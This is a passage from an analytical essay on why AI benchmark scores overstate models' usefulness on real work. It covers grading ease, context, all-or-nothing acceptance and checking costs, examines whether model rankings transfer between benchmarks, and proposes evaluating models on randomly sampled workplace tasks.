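One explanation is that benchmarks favor work that is easy to grade. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* criticizes the trends that experts use to forecast AI progress for relying heavily on easy-to-measure tasks. In Epoch AI's work trial, the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. In August 2025, METR found a similar problem within programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests on about 38% of 18 real tasks, but none of the code that METR reviewed was good enough to add to the project without changes.

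Ease of grading can't be the whole explanation, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on a problem whose result was easy to measure without expert judgment. The models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best method produced only 15% of the human method's gain. The problem was hard because it didn't come with a set of steps to follow.

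Another explanation, though probably only a partial one, is that real work depends on context. METR's contractors took many times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the software, and models usually start each task without that knowledge, as the contractors did. ShellBench and AA-Briefcase also scatter the necessary information over many files. But Epoch AI gave its models what a new employee would get, and they still fell short. In the dinner task, agents found the right restaurant 98% of the time, so finding information was not the main obstacle. Faisal attributes 51% of failures on ShellBench to omissions, in which an agent typically found what it needed but left part of the job undone.

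A third explanation is that people accept or reject a piece of work as a whole, while many benchmarks give credit for parts. AA-Briefcase supports this most directly, because the model that meets the largest share of criteria completes almost none of the same tasks when every criterion must pass. This resembles the dispute about sudden abilities, in which exact-match scoring hid steady progress on single tokens. The explanation also suggests that usefulness could rise quickly later. If a job has eight independent requirements, raising the success rate on each from 94% to 99% raises the share of finished jobs from 61% to 92%.

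A user also has to spend time checking the work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, the model gets it right 62.5% of the time, and the user does it by hand whenever the model fails. If instructing the model and checking the result takes 15 minutes, the average total is 37.5 minutes. If it takes 45 minutes, the average is 67.5 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. METR's first developer trial fits this explanation, since the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reviewing the rest. But METR could not separate the effect of this extra time from other possible causes, such as the developers' deep knowledge of their own code.

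All four explanations have some support, and they apply to different kinds of work. Automatic tests can check a program with little human effort, but they do little to help an architect inspect a floor plan. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file in the right program to notice.

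### Whether rankings carry over

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who worked on the studies of training on the test task described earlier, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning," according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he takes a more modest view of their purpose, arguing that their main scientific value is in ranking models. A score of 80% on one test may not carry over to another, but the model that does better on one will often do better on the other.

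The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues followed the original method to build a new test set. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Unlike those models, which had all trained on the same data, language models train on different data, and some have had more training on a benchmark's format than others. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend giving every model the same task training before comparing them.

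The work trials are a rough test of the claim. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first in Epoch AI's October trial. Artificial Analysis had also tied them at the top of its benchmark index, with 53 points each, and Lee had ranked them first and second on the ECI, two points apart. The two models with the highest benchmark scores were therefore also the best of the six in the trial, but both fell short of an acceptable standard, which could not be seen from their scores.

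Large differences in benchmark scores also seem to predict which model will do better work, but not how much better. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model was only six or seven months behind the closed ones on cybersecurity benchmarks. In Epoch AI's trial, however, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the closed models did best.

The Remote Labor Index provides a cleaner test of the same idea, with an automated judge in place of a benchmark. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on the average for four earlier models. It then applied the judge to two newer ones:

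| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge gave scores that were two to three times too high but still ranked the models almost correctly (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge is therefore useful for tracking relative progress, but not for estimating how many projects AI could take over.

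Rankings carry over less well among models with similar scores. On the ECI, Fable 5.2 scored five points above GPT-6 Astra's October value, although the two scores come from different editions of the index. On ShellBench, Astra led by 0.6 points, which is less than one task in a hundred. Either ranking could be wrong. Rankings also change from field to field. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx but found it weak at software engineering, so a software company that chose a model by its overall rank might choose badly.

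On this evidence, Hardt is right that rankings carry over better than absolute scores, at least when the models are far enough apart. But each comparison involves only a handful of models, and three models will fall into the right order by chance one time in six. An employer also needs more than a ranking, because the best available model may still be too unreliable for the job, or a cheaper, lower-ranked model may already be good enough.

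### Scores against randomly chosen work

A better experiment would score the same models on benchmarks and on real work that nobody had selected with AI in mind. An organization could list everything its staff finished in a month and draw a few hundred tasks at random, before any model attempted them. The sample would include dull tasks, badly described tasks and tasks that are easy for models. A sample of 100 tasks would give a success rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 400 would give it to within about 5.

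Graders should judge the models' work mixed in with employees' work, without knowing which is which. People also miss requirements, and if employees meet a standard only 85% of the time, a model's 65% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. The researchers should record how long it takes to instruct the model, check its work and fix it, because that determines whether the model saves time. They should also have the model attempt each task several times to see whether it fails the same tasks each time.

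The researchers would then have to repeat the trial over several generations of models, using both the old tasks and a fresh random draw. Keeping the tasks that models have mastered would make the rounds comparable, and the new draw would guard against leaks and show how the work is changing. After three or four generations, they could fit a curve relating benchmark scores to the share of work that employers accept, and publish a forecast for the next models before testing them. If the forecast holds, employers in that line of work could use benchmark scores to decide when to hand tasks to models. If it only ranks the models correctly, employers could use the scores to choose which models to try, but would still have to test them on their own work.
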